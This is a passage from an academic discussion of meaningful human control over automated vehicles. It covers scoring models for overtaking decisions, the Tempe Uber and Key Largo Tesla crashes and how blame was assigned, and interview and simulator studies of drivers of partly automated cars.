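Suppose that *Kn* · *Cap* is 0.8. When *R*<sub>dur</sub> is 0.8, the car overtakes only if its safety score is above 0.5. If a longer wait has lowered *R*<sub>dur</sub> to 0.4, a score just over 0.25 is enough. The longer the driver has waited, the less safety the car requires before it passes the cyclist. Few people would choose this as a moral standard, although many human drivers behave this way.

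Calvert and Mecacci ran 200 encounters. The cyclist weaved along at 4 metres per second, and the car's preferred speed was 12. Once the car had begun to overtake, it carried on whatever the cyclist did. If the cyclist drifted into its path, which on a real street could mean a collision, the software recorded a "bad experience" and left slightly more room in later encounters. Over the 200 runs, bad experiences became rarer, the car passed sooner, and the MHC score rose.

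Part of that rise comes from the formula, since *Kn* increases with every encounter, whatever the car has learned. The tracing score also has little to do with people, because Calvert and Mecacci assume that the driver or the designers know their responsibilities and leave this part of the condition out. The score then depends on the car's experience and record, so a car that nobody understands could get the maximum score.

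The model adds the scores for the two conditions, so a high score for one can make up for a low score for the other, whereas the 2018 account requires both conditions. Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that adding the scores and weighting them equally are arbitrary choices, and that the total makes most sense for comparing one situation with another. They also exclude laws, norms and values as too complex to quantify, so their car has no access to the distant reasons that stopped John.

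### What eighteen experts would do behind a cyclist

To find out which reasons a car should consider, Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. Nearly all worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. Their answers yielded 13 categories of reasons:

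- safety, comfort, efficiency and environmental impact
- rule compliance, fairness, social appropriateness, cultural adaptation and public acceptance
- interaction with other road users
- continuous control, the driver's readiness and the handover between car and driver.

The researchers also sorted the reasons into four levels, adding a level for norms and values to Michon's three. They first did this independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.77 for moral reasons and 0.62 for tactical ones, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones. They then settled their differences by discussion. The disagreement is a problem for the two-rule algorithm, which needs a definite order of reasons, because a car on the road cannot settle such differences by discussion.

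Suryana then showed the experts a video in which an automated car, taking a passenger to an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the other lane, which is empty. The two-rule algorithm is easy to apply here, since the traffic law is the most distant reason and the car must therefore stay behind the cyclist.

Most of the experts who said what the car should do disagreed with that answer and thought the car should cross the line and pass. Only one, a specialist in the law of automated vehicles, said outright that it should stay behind. Those in favour of passing pointed out that a car following closely can frighten a cyclist, and that a slow queue frustrates other drivers and adds to emissions. Experts on both sides cited safety. Five expected the passenger to take control and overtake manually, but in a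 car built like John's, the steering wheel would come loose if the passenger tried this.

Suryana also asked the experts to rank the intentions of three people. Of the 17 who did, 12 put the cyclist first, 5 the road policymaker and none the passenger. The eighteenth refused, saying that law and safety should decide the matter rather than preferences. Suryana derived an order of priority from the interviews that differs from the one on the proximity scale. In this order, the most vulnerable person's safety comes first. The car obeys the law by default, but it may depart from the law if it can do so safely and strict obedience would endanger that person or harm the common interest. It may not do so merely for its occupants' convenience.

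This order takes account of moral weight, which the scale leaves out. It also reflects the views of a small group of mostly Western experts about one stretch of road, with no input from cyclists.

### Scoring impatience

In a simulation of a similar road, Suryana rated from 0 to 1 how well the car's behaviour fit each of three people's reasons.

| Person | Reason | When the score starts to fall |
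|---|---|---|
| Road policymaker | Keep cars in their lane | When the car crosses the centre line |
| Cyclist | Ride safely and in comfort | When the car comes within 8 metres, and further once it has been that close for 5 seconds |
| Driver | Arrive soon | When the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist |

A supervising program calculates the scores continuously. If any of them drops below 0.7, it tells the car's planner to look for a new path. For a driver who has been stuck behind the cyclist for *t* seconds, with *t* above 10, the score is

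$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-0.2\,(t - 10)}.$$

After 11 seconds the score is *e*<sup>−0.2</sup> ≈ 0.82, and after 12 seconds it is *e*<sup>−0.4</sup> ≈ 0.67. It falls to 0.7 at about 11.8 seconds, close to the 11.5 seconds that Suryana reports for the simulation.

The planner compares paths by their cost, a weighted sum of four terms:

$$J = w_1 J_{\text{length}} + w_2 J_{\text{smoothness}} + w_3 J_{\text{clearance}} + w_4 J_{\text{rules}}.$$

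Normally the penalty for breaking a rule is so high that the planner treats the oncoming lane almost as a solid obstacle. After an alarm, the planner can lower this penalty and search again. In the simulation, it found a path around the cyclist, and the car reached its goal in 18 seconds. Without the supervising program, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped while the car passed, and then all three scores returned to 1.

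The scoring depends on several moral judgements. The policymaker's score falls by the same kind of formula as the driver's, with metres across the centre line in place of seconds of waiting and the same constant of 0.2. One metre across the line therefore lowers the policymaker's score as much as an eleventh second of waiting lowers the driver's. Suryana drew on studies of drivers and cyclists for the tolerance limits, but no study of behaviour can show that these should count equally. Applying the threshold of 0.7 to everyone is also a moral judgement, and so is the choice of whom to score, which leaves out anyone who might be coming the other way. The planner would try to avoid hitting an oncoming driver, but that driver's reasons have no score.

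The simulation also fits poorly with the experts' view that a car should not break a rule for its occupants' convenience alone. The cyclist had reasons to want the car gone, but Suryana attributes the alarm to the driver's score. Suryana replies in effect that the alarm only signals a mismatch between the car's behaviour and someone's reasons, and that deciding between conflicting reasons is left for further work.

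Suryana designed a second planner for that task. It scores whole paths in advance, gives each person's reasons an adjustable weight and penalises paths that neglect anyone. In tests on an overtaking scenario, a small change in the weights could switch the car from one manoeuvre to another.

A plain weighted average, simpler than this planner and with invented scores, shows how that can happen. In this example, staying behind the cyclist scores 1 for the policymaker, 0.5 for the cyclist and 0.2 for the driver, while passing scores 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The policymaker's score has a weight of *w*, and the other two each have a weight of (1 − *w*)/2. If *w* is 0.45, staying behind totals 0.643 and passing totals 0.648, so the car crosses the line. If *w* is 0.46, the totals are 0.649 and 0.643, so the car stays behind. An engineer who makes this small change to *w* decides whether every car of that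 model breaks the law to pass a cyclist. To meet the tracing condition, someone at the company has to understand this effect.

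## The Tempe and Key Largo crashes: who was held responsible

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, a Tesla driver using Autopilot ran through a junction, hit a parked car and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. In each car, the person in the driver's seat could have braked but was distracted by a phone. The operator of the Uber car received three years' probation, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. A jury in Florida ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

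### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's software drove the car on routes the company had mapped in advance. Rafaela Vasquez, a paid operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much as a driver must at level 2. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a lit road when Herzberg crossed its path away from any crosswalk. The table uses data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

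| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classes her by turns as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, never in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suspends braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
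| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her moving across the road. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently tracked that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber should have expected people to cross there, because its operators routinely encountered them, its training course covered them, and its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

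Uber had programmed the one-second suspension of braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the suspension began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, although harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

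The Volvo also had an emergency brake, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving. Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

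Vasquez had causal control in the sense that braking or turning the wheel would have overridden the software at any time. The software steered the car and controlled its speed until 0.02 seconds before the impact. But for most of the last 1.2 seconds, neither Vasquez nor the software could have prevented the crash. The software was holding back the brakes and leaving Vasquez to handle the emergency, but Vasquez got no warning and looked up too late to stop the car.

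### Who understood the risk at Uber?

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

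Calvert and colleagues, who relied on the NTSB's preliminary report, were unsure how well the operator knew the car. Based on the final report, she seems to fit the tracing condition better than the driver at Williston. She had at least three weeks of training, which included a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and had driven this route 73 times with the software on. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. She presumably also knew that others could blame her, since supervising the car was her job and Uber dismissed operators for using a phone.

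Calvert and colleagues would probably still say that she failed the condition. They count the ability to do the task as part of understanding the system. The NTSB shares their doubt that people can monitor a machine well, and adds that people get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. That is a good excuse for an operator whose mind wanders in the second hour of a shift, but a poor one for someone who has a television show playing from the start of the trip. The NTSB calls her behaviour deliberate in one place and a typical effect of automation in another.

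Uber had made such behaviour more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera faced each operator. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings, yet in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. They dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The managers therefore knew that some operators looked at phones, and the engineers knew that the car depended on the operator in an emergency.

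The tracing condition requires one person who can put such facts together. Uber's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was responsible for safety management but had no experience in it. On the weaker reading of the condition, the head of operations was in a position to understand the danger and can fairly be blamed for not understanding it. The stronger reading requires actual understanding, and possibly nobody at Uber had that.

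### How the criminal case ended

The prosecutor for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before and passed the case to the County Attorney in Yavapai, another Arizona county. In a letter to him, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days of the crash, on terms that the family's lawyer did not reveal (Vanian, 2018).

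Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years' supervised probation and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. According to NHPR, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was only a matter of time.

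Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which Arizona law defines as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The case ended without a conviction for the death itself. Because the plea was a bargain, it does not show what a jury would have decided.

The outcome fits the tracing condition for Vasquez, because she was trained, knew her duty and could stop the car. It fits less well for Uber. The NTSB listed three company failings that contributed to the crash: Uber assessed risks poorly, oversaw its operators ineffectively and did too little to keep them alert. Prosecutors may have had sound legal reasons not to charge a corporation, but the public cannot judge those reasons without an explanation. This is a small example of the public accountability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe.

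### The verdict against Tesla

George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo when he dropped his phone and took his eyes off the road. The car went through a T-shaped junction and hit Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who survived with grave injuries (CBS News). According to CarPro, a motoring site, the car had run a stop sign and struck the parked Chevrolet Tahoe they were standing beside.

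On Tesla's account of the crash, McGee had more causal control than the Williston driver. In a statement that Cases of Note (2025) reproduces, the company said he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, "which overrode Autopilot", as he searched for the phone. If that is right, McGee was setting the speed himself, and Autopilot was at most steering. He could have braked whether or not his foot was on the accelerator, but he was not looking at the road and had no reason to think he needed to.

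On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible. Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) summarised the decision as finding that Autopilot had enabled McGee to look away and had then failed to warn him that the road was ending. The lawyer for Benavides's family argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. The NTSB had criticised the same choice in its report on Williston, two years before the Key Largo crash.

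The jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's share in millions of dollars was therefore

$$0.33 \times (59 + 70) = 42.57.$$

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, all against Tesla. The court entered judgment for these amounts in August 2025. Tesla said it would appeal, and Marquette University Law School warned that a higher court might reduce or overturn the award.

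The two halves of the tracing condition were split between the driver and Tesla, much as they were at Williston. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case* quotes Tesla as saying that McGee had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day. If so, he understood that others could blame him. But if he had fully understood that the car might carry on past the end of the road, he would have had a strong reason not to look for his phone just then. Tesla's engineers knew where Autopilot was meant to work, but the company maintained that the driver was solely at fault.

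However, a company's statement after losing a trial is weak evidence of what its engineers believed in 2019. Some engineers may have known the system's limits and felt answerable for them. The jury did not have to determine whether any did, because it was judging Tesla as a single legal person.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a pattern in how people assign blame after an accident with an automated system. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. The pilots of flight 447 suddenly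 had to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnected, and they misunderstood what the aircraft was doing.

The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, and the company that had written the software, disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second operator faced no criminal penalty. But Vasquez could have prevented the crash. If she had been watching the road and had still hit Herzberg because she trusted the software and waited a fraction of a second too long for it to brake, convicting her would have been a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

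A defender of Elish's idea could say that power comes in degrees. Uber chose to rely on a kind of attention that people are bad at sustaining, so Vasquez had less power than the two to four seconds suggest. This argument supports dividing the blame, as her lawyer asked the judge to do, but not excusing her altogether.

At Key Largo, the idea describes Tesla's defence better than it describes the verdict. Tesla tried to put all the blame on the driver, McGee, but the jury assigned him two-thirds of it. He had looked away from the road of his own accord, and according to Tesla he was also pressing the accelerator, so it would be hard to argue that he had little power to prevent the crash.

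The two outcomes probably differ largely because one case was criminal and the other civil. A criminal case needs a defendant whose guilt the state can prove beyond reasonable doubt, and the person in the driver's seat is the easiest to identify. In 2022, California prosecutors likewise charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter after his car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people. In a civil case, the victims choose whom to sue, and they have good reason to include a company that can pay damages.

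### Are there responsibility gaps at all?

Some philosophers deny that machines create a special problem of responsibility. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) defend autonomous weapons by comparing them with other engineered products. Society tolerates a certain rate of failure in a bridge or a medicine. If a robot exceeds the tolerated rate, the people who built, approved or deployed it are to blame. If it meets the standard and still kills someone wrongly, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the same is true when a sound bridge collapses in a freak storm. On this view, the test is whether using the machine distributes risk fairly.

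In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2020) starts instead from the many ways people hold one another responsible. They blame, demand explanations and expect others to put things right. Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology, so the difficulty of finding one culprit does not leave a responsibility gap.

The Key Largo verdict does not settle whether such philosophers are right, because the law requires shares of fault to add up to 100%. A car with automation killed someone, and eight jurors divided the responsibility between two parties who blamed each other. Once the jurors had found someone liable, they could not set aside 20% of the death as nobody's fault, so their percentages would look just as complete if there were a gap in responsibility.

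A stronger reply is that a party can be civilly liable without meeting the conditions for moral blame. The two cases had different legal outcomes, which rested on quite different requirements.

| Outcome | What the law required | Knowledge or intent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's settlement with the family | An agreement | No |
| Tesla's share of the compensation | A defect that was a legal cause of the harm | No |
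| Tesla's punitive damages | Gross negligence, meaning conscious disregard or indifference to life and safety | Yes |
| Vasquez's conviction | Recklessness | Yes |

A maker can owe compensation for a defective product even if its engineers were careful and could not have known about the defect. There are good reasons for this rule, since the maker can spread the cost over all its customers and liability gives it an incentive to build safer products. But neither reason depends on whether anyone deserves blame, so Matthias's gap could exist even if every victim were fully compensated.

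The punitive damages complicate this reply because they depended on a state of mind. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the judge told the jurors to consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger and the degree of its misconduct. The jurors came close to blaming the company morally when they awarded $200 million. But a corporation can know things that no single employee knows, since one fact may be in an engineer's test results and another in a lawyer's file. The jury's finding about Tesla does not identify anyone who knew both facts.

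Compensation also does not satisfy some of Tigard's other practices. Before the trial, Tesla repeatedly denied having certain evidence about the crash. The plaintiffs hired a forensic data expert who found it, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, according to Value the Markets. The families got their explanation because they could afford to sue, or found lawyers who could. A law that names a responsible party in advance, as Britain's now does, can spare victims from having to find out who should pay, but they may still need the data to learn what happened.

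Simpson and Müller are more persuasive about blame in both cases. The weaknesses of the Uber software and of Autopilot were foreseeable, so the people who put these cars on the road without adequate safeguards can share the blame with the drivers who looked away from the road. Both crashes are therefore poor tests of Matthias's argument, which concerns machines whose behaviour nobody could have predicted.

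## Interviews and simulator tests with drivers of partly automated cars

The blame a distracted driver deserves depends partly on how hard it is to keep watching a car that drives itself. Psychologists studied similar tasks in industry and the armed forces long before such cars existed. More recently, researchers at Delft have interviewed drivers and recorded their steering to find out how far meaningful human control can be measured.

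### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when something happens that the designers did not plan for. Those are the hardest moments of the job, and the operator has had less practice than someone who does all of it by hand. A driver whose car has kept its lane all winter may be out of practice when it stops steering on an icy bend.

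Watching is also hard in itself. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported its rare jumps of two steps at once. They missed more of these after the first half hour. According to research that Suryana reviews, people pay less attention when a task is undemanding. Sina Nordhoff and colleagues found that some Tesla drivers looked around like passengers and some had slept at the wheel.

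Taking over also takes time. A driver who is reading a message has to look up, work out what is wrong and choose what to do. Suppose this takes her three seconds. At 120 km/h the car meanwhile travels

$$3 \times \frac{120}{3.6} = 100 \text{ metres}.$$

A driver already looking at the road may need less time, and one who has been asleep will need much more. Even an attentive driver cannot always override the car. Suryana cites a 2023 study by Paula and colleagues in which 78% of drivers could not override "phantom braking", when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

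### What each automation level asks of the driver

The engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three ways people control a machine. Skill-based behaviour, such as holding a lane, needs almost no thought. In rule-based behaviour, the person applies a rule she has learned, such as who gives way at a roundabout. In knowledge-based behaviour, she has no rule to apply and must reason from what she knows about similar situations, which is slower.

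Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) combined this scheme with the SAE levels in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*. They used European standards for driving skills and road rules to work out how many tasks remain, disappear or appear as automation increases. The need for skill- and rule-based behaviour falls quickly and unevenly, while drivers need more knowledge-based behaviour, which people find harder.

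They found that the mismatch between demands and abilities is critical around level 3. At that level, when the car prompts the driver to take over, she has to understand a traffic situation she had no duty to follow. However, the framework deals with tasks, and counting them gives little indication of how dangerous each one is. The people behind the wheel in the Williston, Tempe and Key Largo crashes all had a level 2 task.

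Heikoop and other researchers also discussed automation with a focus group of 11 Dutch driving examiners. The examiners thought that carmakers were introducing driver assistance improperly, because nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure that buyers understood it. They came close to describing a failure of tracing, like the case of the engineer, the dealer and the buyer who each left the explaining to someone else.

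The examiners disagreed about the remedy. Some doubted that people could learn to use such systems through training and thought responsibility should not lie with the driver. Others preferred that drivers learn from experience, which leaves open who is responsible while a driver is still inexperienced. The group advised against making supervision a main part of driving or of driver training. They said that supervising well takes extensive training and personal qualities that not everyone has.

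A different group of 11 experts, from universities, research institutes, companies and government agencies, was more hopeful about training. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report that these experts judged that drivers often lack meaningful control at levels 2 and 3. Drivers overestimate the car, and some do not know which mode it is in. The experts proposed regular reassessment of drivers and more simulator practice, as airline pilots have. But airlines can select their pilots, whereas carmakers sell to almost anyone. If the examiners are right about the personal qualities, simulator practice would help some drivers, but others would still be unable to do the task.

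Both groups gave opinions without testing any drivers. Calvert and Zgonnikov also describe level 3 as requiring constant vigilance, which SAE does not require. Their experts' main complaint still holds, because a person who is allowed to stop watching must still be ready to take over when the car alerts her.

### What Tesla drivers said about their cars

Suryana looked for tracking and tracing in 103 interviews with Tesla drivers, 99 of which were usable. Nordhoff had collected the interviews to study why drivers switch the automation off. They took place by video call and lasted 78 minutes on average. The drivers used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, both level 2 systems. FSD Beta was a test version that also made turns and handled city streets.

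To study tracking, Suryana used a program to search the transcripts for driving words such as "brake" and check the next 20 words for terms such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then read the passages it found and judged whether the car had done what the driver expected. The table adds up their results for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping a lane.

| What the driver felt | Car did what the driver expected | Car did not |
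|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 passages | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

In every passage where drivers said they felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they expected. It had also failed to do so in 13 of the 54 passages where they said they felt safe. The researchers used the same words to judge both whether drivers felt safe and whether the car had done what they expected, so their coding may account for part of the pattern.

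In one of the 13 passages, a driver describes keeping a foot near the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, and feeling very safe because "I can quickly override it". This feeling of safety was based on causal control, because the driver relied on being able to correct the car, which had not responded to the driver's reasons.

Another driver felt safe although the car kept moving into lanes that did not look faster but turned out to be faster several seconds later. Suryana counts this as a failure of tracking because the driver had not expected the manoeuvre. On the proximity scale it looks more like a success, since the car fulfilled the driver's wish to get ahead better than the driver's own choice of lane would have. If tracking concerns normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp argues, a driver's surprise is poor evidence that a car has failed to track them.

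In a second analysis, Suryana compared what drivers said about four safety features with Tesla's published descriptions of them, and noted whether the drivers felt safe. Blind-spot warnings and lane keeping did well on both counts in more than 80% of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings did worse. Drivers described phantom braking, and one had to steer round a piece of wood on the highway that the car did not react to.

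Some features bothered drivers even when they worked as Tesla intended. One driver complained that the car warned and braked for a vehicle turning about 200 metres ahead, though that vehicle would easily have cleared the road before the car arrived. Suryana treats this as the car tracking the maker's expectations but not the driver's. The analysis takes the maker's expectations from what Tesla's website says the feature should do, so a company could improve its car's score by promising less.

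### Knowing the duty and keeping it

Suryana applied the tracing condition to the driver, because Tesla makes the driver responsible. Tesla had warned FSD users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel, pay constant attention and be ready to act. Suryana turned these instructions into criteria and sorted the drivers' answers by theme.

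Thirty-nine drivers said they kept both hands on the wheel, and 13 said they kept one hand on it. Several had worked out how little force they needed to apply for the car's sensor to register it. One let a hand hang from the bottom of the rim so that its weight prevented warnings. The NTSB had criticised this test of driver attention after the Williston crash.

Many drivers said they were tense and ready to intervene when using FSD Beta in a city, which one called being "hyper aware", but looked at the scenery when using Autopilot on a familiar highway. A few said that automation made them more attentive, though interviews alone cannot confirm this. They explained that they no longer had to make small steering corrections, so they could check their mirrors and look further ahead.

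The drivers accepted that they were responsible. One expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot, and another said that a crash would not be Tesla's fault. Yet some of them admitted to watching less as they grew comfortable. Knowing that they are responsible evidently does not make drivers able, or willing, to keep watching for hours.

This is a problem for meaningful human control at level 2. As a car responds better to its driver's wishes, she has less reason to watch it. Better tracking may therefore weaken tracing, if tracing requires a driver who is ready to act. The conflict goes away only if the car no longer depends on her or someone else satisfies the tracing condition.

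Suryana concludes that neither system fully meets the standard, but the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that many drivers cannot be relied on to satisfy the tracing condition. An engineer at Tesla might still satisfy it, and Suryana interviewed no engineers. The criteria also test whether drivers follow instructions more than whether they understand the system. A driver can hold the wheel with both hands without knowing that her car ignores crossing lorries.

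The sample probably makes the cars and their drivers look better than they are, because Nordhoff recruited most of the participants through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had admitted people to FSD Beta partly because they had high safety scores. Nearly all the participants lived in North America. Nordhoff did not ask them about meaningful human control, so Suryana had to infer their views on it from answers to other questions.

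### Two ways to share a steering wheel

Suryana and colleagues used a simulator to record what drivers did as well as what they said. They recruited 24 people, 13 men and 11 women, aged 23 to 36, mostly from Delft University of Technology. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. Participants had no pedals, and the car drove at a constant 50 km/h on a rural road with one lane in each direction. They had to overtake vehicles travelling at 40 km/h while others came towards them.

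After some practice, each participant drove once by hand and eight times with automation. The automation followed a recorded path that led each time into a motorcyclist whom the software had supposedly failed to detect. The motorcyclist's place in the traffic varied. The car gave no warning, so the participant had to notice the danger and steer away.

The experiment compared two control modes, with four drives in each:

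- In *haptic shared control*, the person and the automation both turn the wheel all the time, and each can feel the other's force.
- In *traded control*, only one of them steers. If the person pushes hard enough, the automation lets go for one second, in which the car travels about 14 metres. If the person then stops pushing, it gradually takes the wheel back.

After each automated drive, the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from a list of properties that other researchers had derived from tracking and tracing, and two concerned safety and trust. The researchers also measured reaction time, the conflict between the participant's force and the car's, the greatest force on the wheel, how often the participant reversed the steering, and how often the participant's force passed the takeover threshold. For the car's motion, they measured how jerky the ride was, how close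 in time the car came to hitting the motorcyclist, and how far it strayed from the recorded path. They later added the time spent in the overtaking lane.

To compare the modes, they fitted a model of the form

$$\text{rating} = a + b \cdot \text{mode} + \sum_k c_k m_k + u + e.$$

Here *m*<sub>k</sub> are the measures of driving, *u* is the participant's baseline rating and *e* is what the model leaves unexplained. The model includes a baseline because some people give everything an 8 and others never go above 6. The number *b* estimates how much the rating changes between modes when the driving measures stay the same.

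| Statement | Traded control compared with shared control | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | −1.03 | Yes |
| The car understood my intentions | −0.38 | No |
| I understood the car's behaviour | −0.85 | Yes |
| The car and I worked towards the same goal | −0.79 | Yes |
| I felt responsible for the driving | −0.28 | No |
| I felt safe | −1.17 | Yes |
| I trusted the car | −0.68 | Yes, but weaker |

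Participants thus preferred shared control on most measures. In that mode they also reacted sooner, by 1.33 standard deviations, used less peak force and pushed past the threshold more often. Pushing past the threshold does not switch anything off in shared control, so it does not mean the same in both modes. Participants in shared control may also have more easily reached the force that counted as a reaction, because they were already steering along with the car.

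Before the experiment, the researchers made 15 predictions about how specific measures would relate to specific ratings. The results supported only one of them. The more the person and the car steered against each other, the less the person felt that the car understood their intentions (*c* = −0.34). The researchers then searched all nine measures and seven ratings for other links, in both modes together and in each separately. Of these 189 tests, 16 gave a result below the usual 5% threshold. About nine would do so by chance if there were no links, so any of the 16 may be a false positive.

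Participants' written answers gave some of the reasons. They disliked it when the wheel pushed against them or the car returned to its lane too early, and they liked small corrections that matched what they wanted to do. Two researchers labelled these answers and agreed on 79% of 53 items. Cohen's kappa was nevertheless −0.07, slightly worse than chance, because both had marked almost every theme as present and would have agreed on about 80% by chance. Suryana prefers Gwet's AC1, a statistic that handles such lopsided data better, which came to 0.75. The two researchers settled their differences by discussion.

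The participants were young, most were students or academics, and many had little experience of automated cars. The experiment was also a weak test of complacency, because the system headed for a motorcyclist on every drive and so gave participants good reason to stay alert. Suryana nevertheless describes the set-up as reproducing the conditions in which complacency might arise. The paper on the experiment was still in preparation when Suryana defended the dissertation in June 2026.

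### What a steering record can and cannot show

Suryana concludes that driving data can capture aspects of tracking during particular events, but that tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone". The finding about conflict supports the first claim. When the driver pulls left and the car pulls right, sensors in the wheel detect that the car is not doing what she intends. These readings cover only her immediate intentions, which are at the near end of the proximity scale. If she wants to do 90 outside a school and the car does so, the sensors detect no conflict, even if parents and the traffic authority want the car to go slower.

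The experiment is weaker evidence about tracing than it seems. None of the predicted measures correlated with feeling responsible, but with 24 people a modest correlation could easily go undetected. The researchers had also told all participants beforehand that they were responsible for safety, which left less room for the ratings to differ. Finally, a rating of how responsible someone feels does not measure whether they understand the car.

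A better argument for Suryana's conclusion is that two drivers can produce identical steering records when only one of them has the understanding that tracing requires. Both might steer away from the motorcyclist at the same instant and with the same force, one because she knew that the software sometimes misses motorcycles and was watching for it, the other because he was startled, with no idea that this could happen. If the person who meets the tracing condition is an engineer in an office, she does not appear in the record at all.

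A longer record of a driver's behaviour can be good evidence of what she knows about the car. If she takes over before every junction where the system tends to fail, she probably knows about the weakness. Her behaviour is much weaker evidence of whether she knows that others may blame her, since a person can brake carefully for fear of being hurt without thinking about blame.

Causal control is easier to measure because reaction time, force and takeovers are facts about a person's inputs and their effects. A researcher measuring tracking also has to decide whose reasons count, and one measuring tracing has to decide what somebody understood. Instruments can help with both only after the researcher has made these decisions.

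### Feeling in control and feeling responsible

Drivers' feelings of control may not fill this gap, even though the standard is about people. In the simulator, shared control raised participants' rating for "sufficient control" by about a point, although the car was no better at responding to the reason that mattered most, the motorcyclist. The software followed the same kind of path in both modes and failed to respond to the motorcyclist in both.

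One could fairly reply that the tracking condition applies to the person and the car together, and that the pair did respond sooner in shared control. But the evidence for this is the reaction time, not the participants' feeling of control. Participants who reacted later even tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, though this result was one of the 16 that could be accidental. Suryana suggests that a late correction has to be larger, so people may notice their own part in it more and therefore feel more in control.

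A feeling of responsibility bears more directly on the tracing condition. A driver who sincerely says "this would be my fault" has probably met the part about blame, provided that it really would be her fault. But the attentive woman whose car lurched onto the shoulder might feel guilty without deserving any blame. Accepting blame also doesn't show that a driver knew what the car could do.

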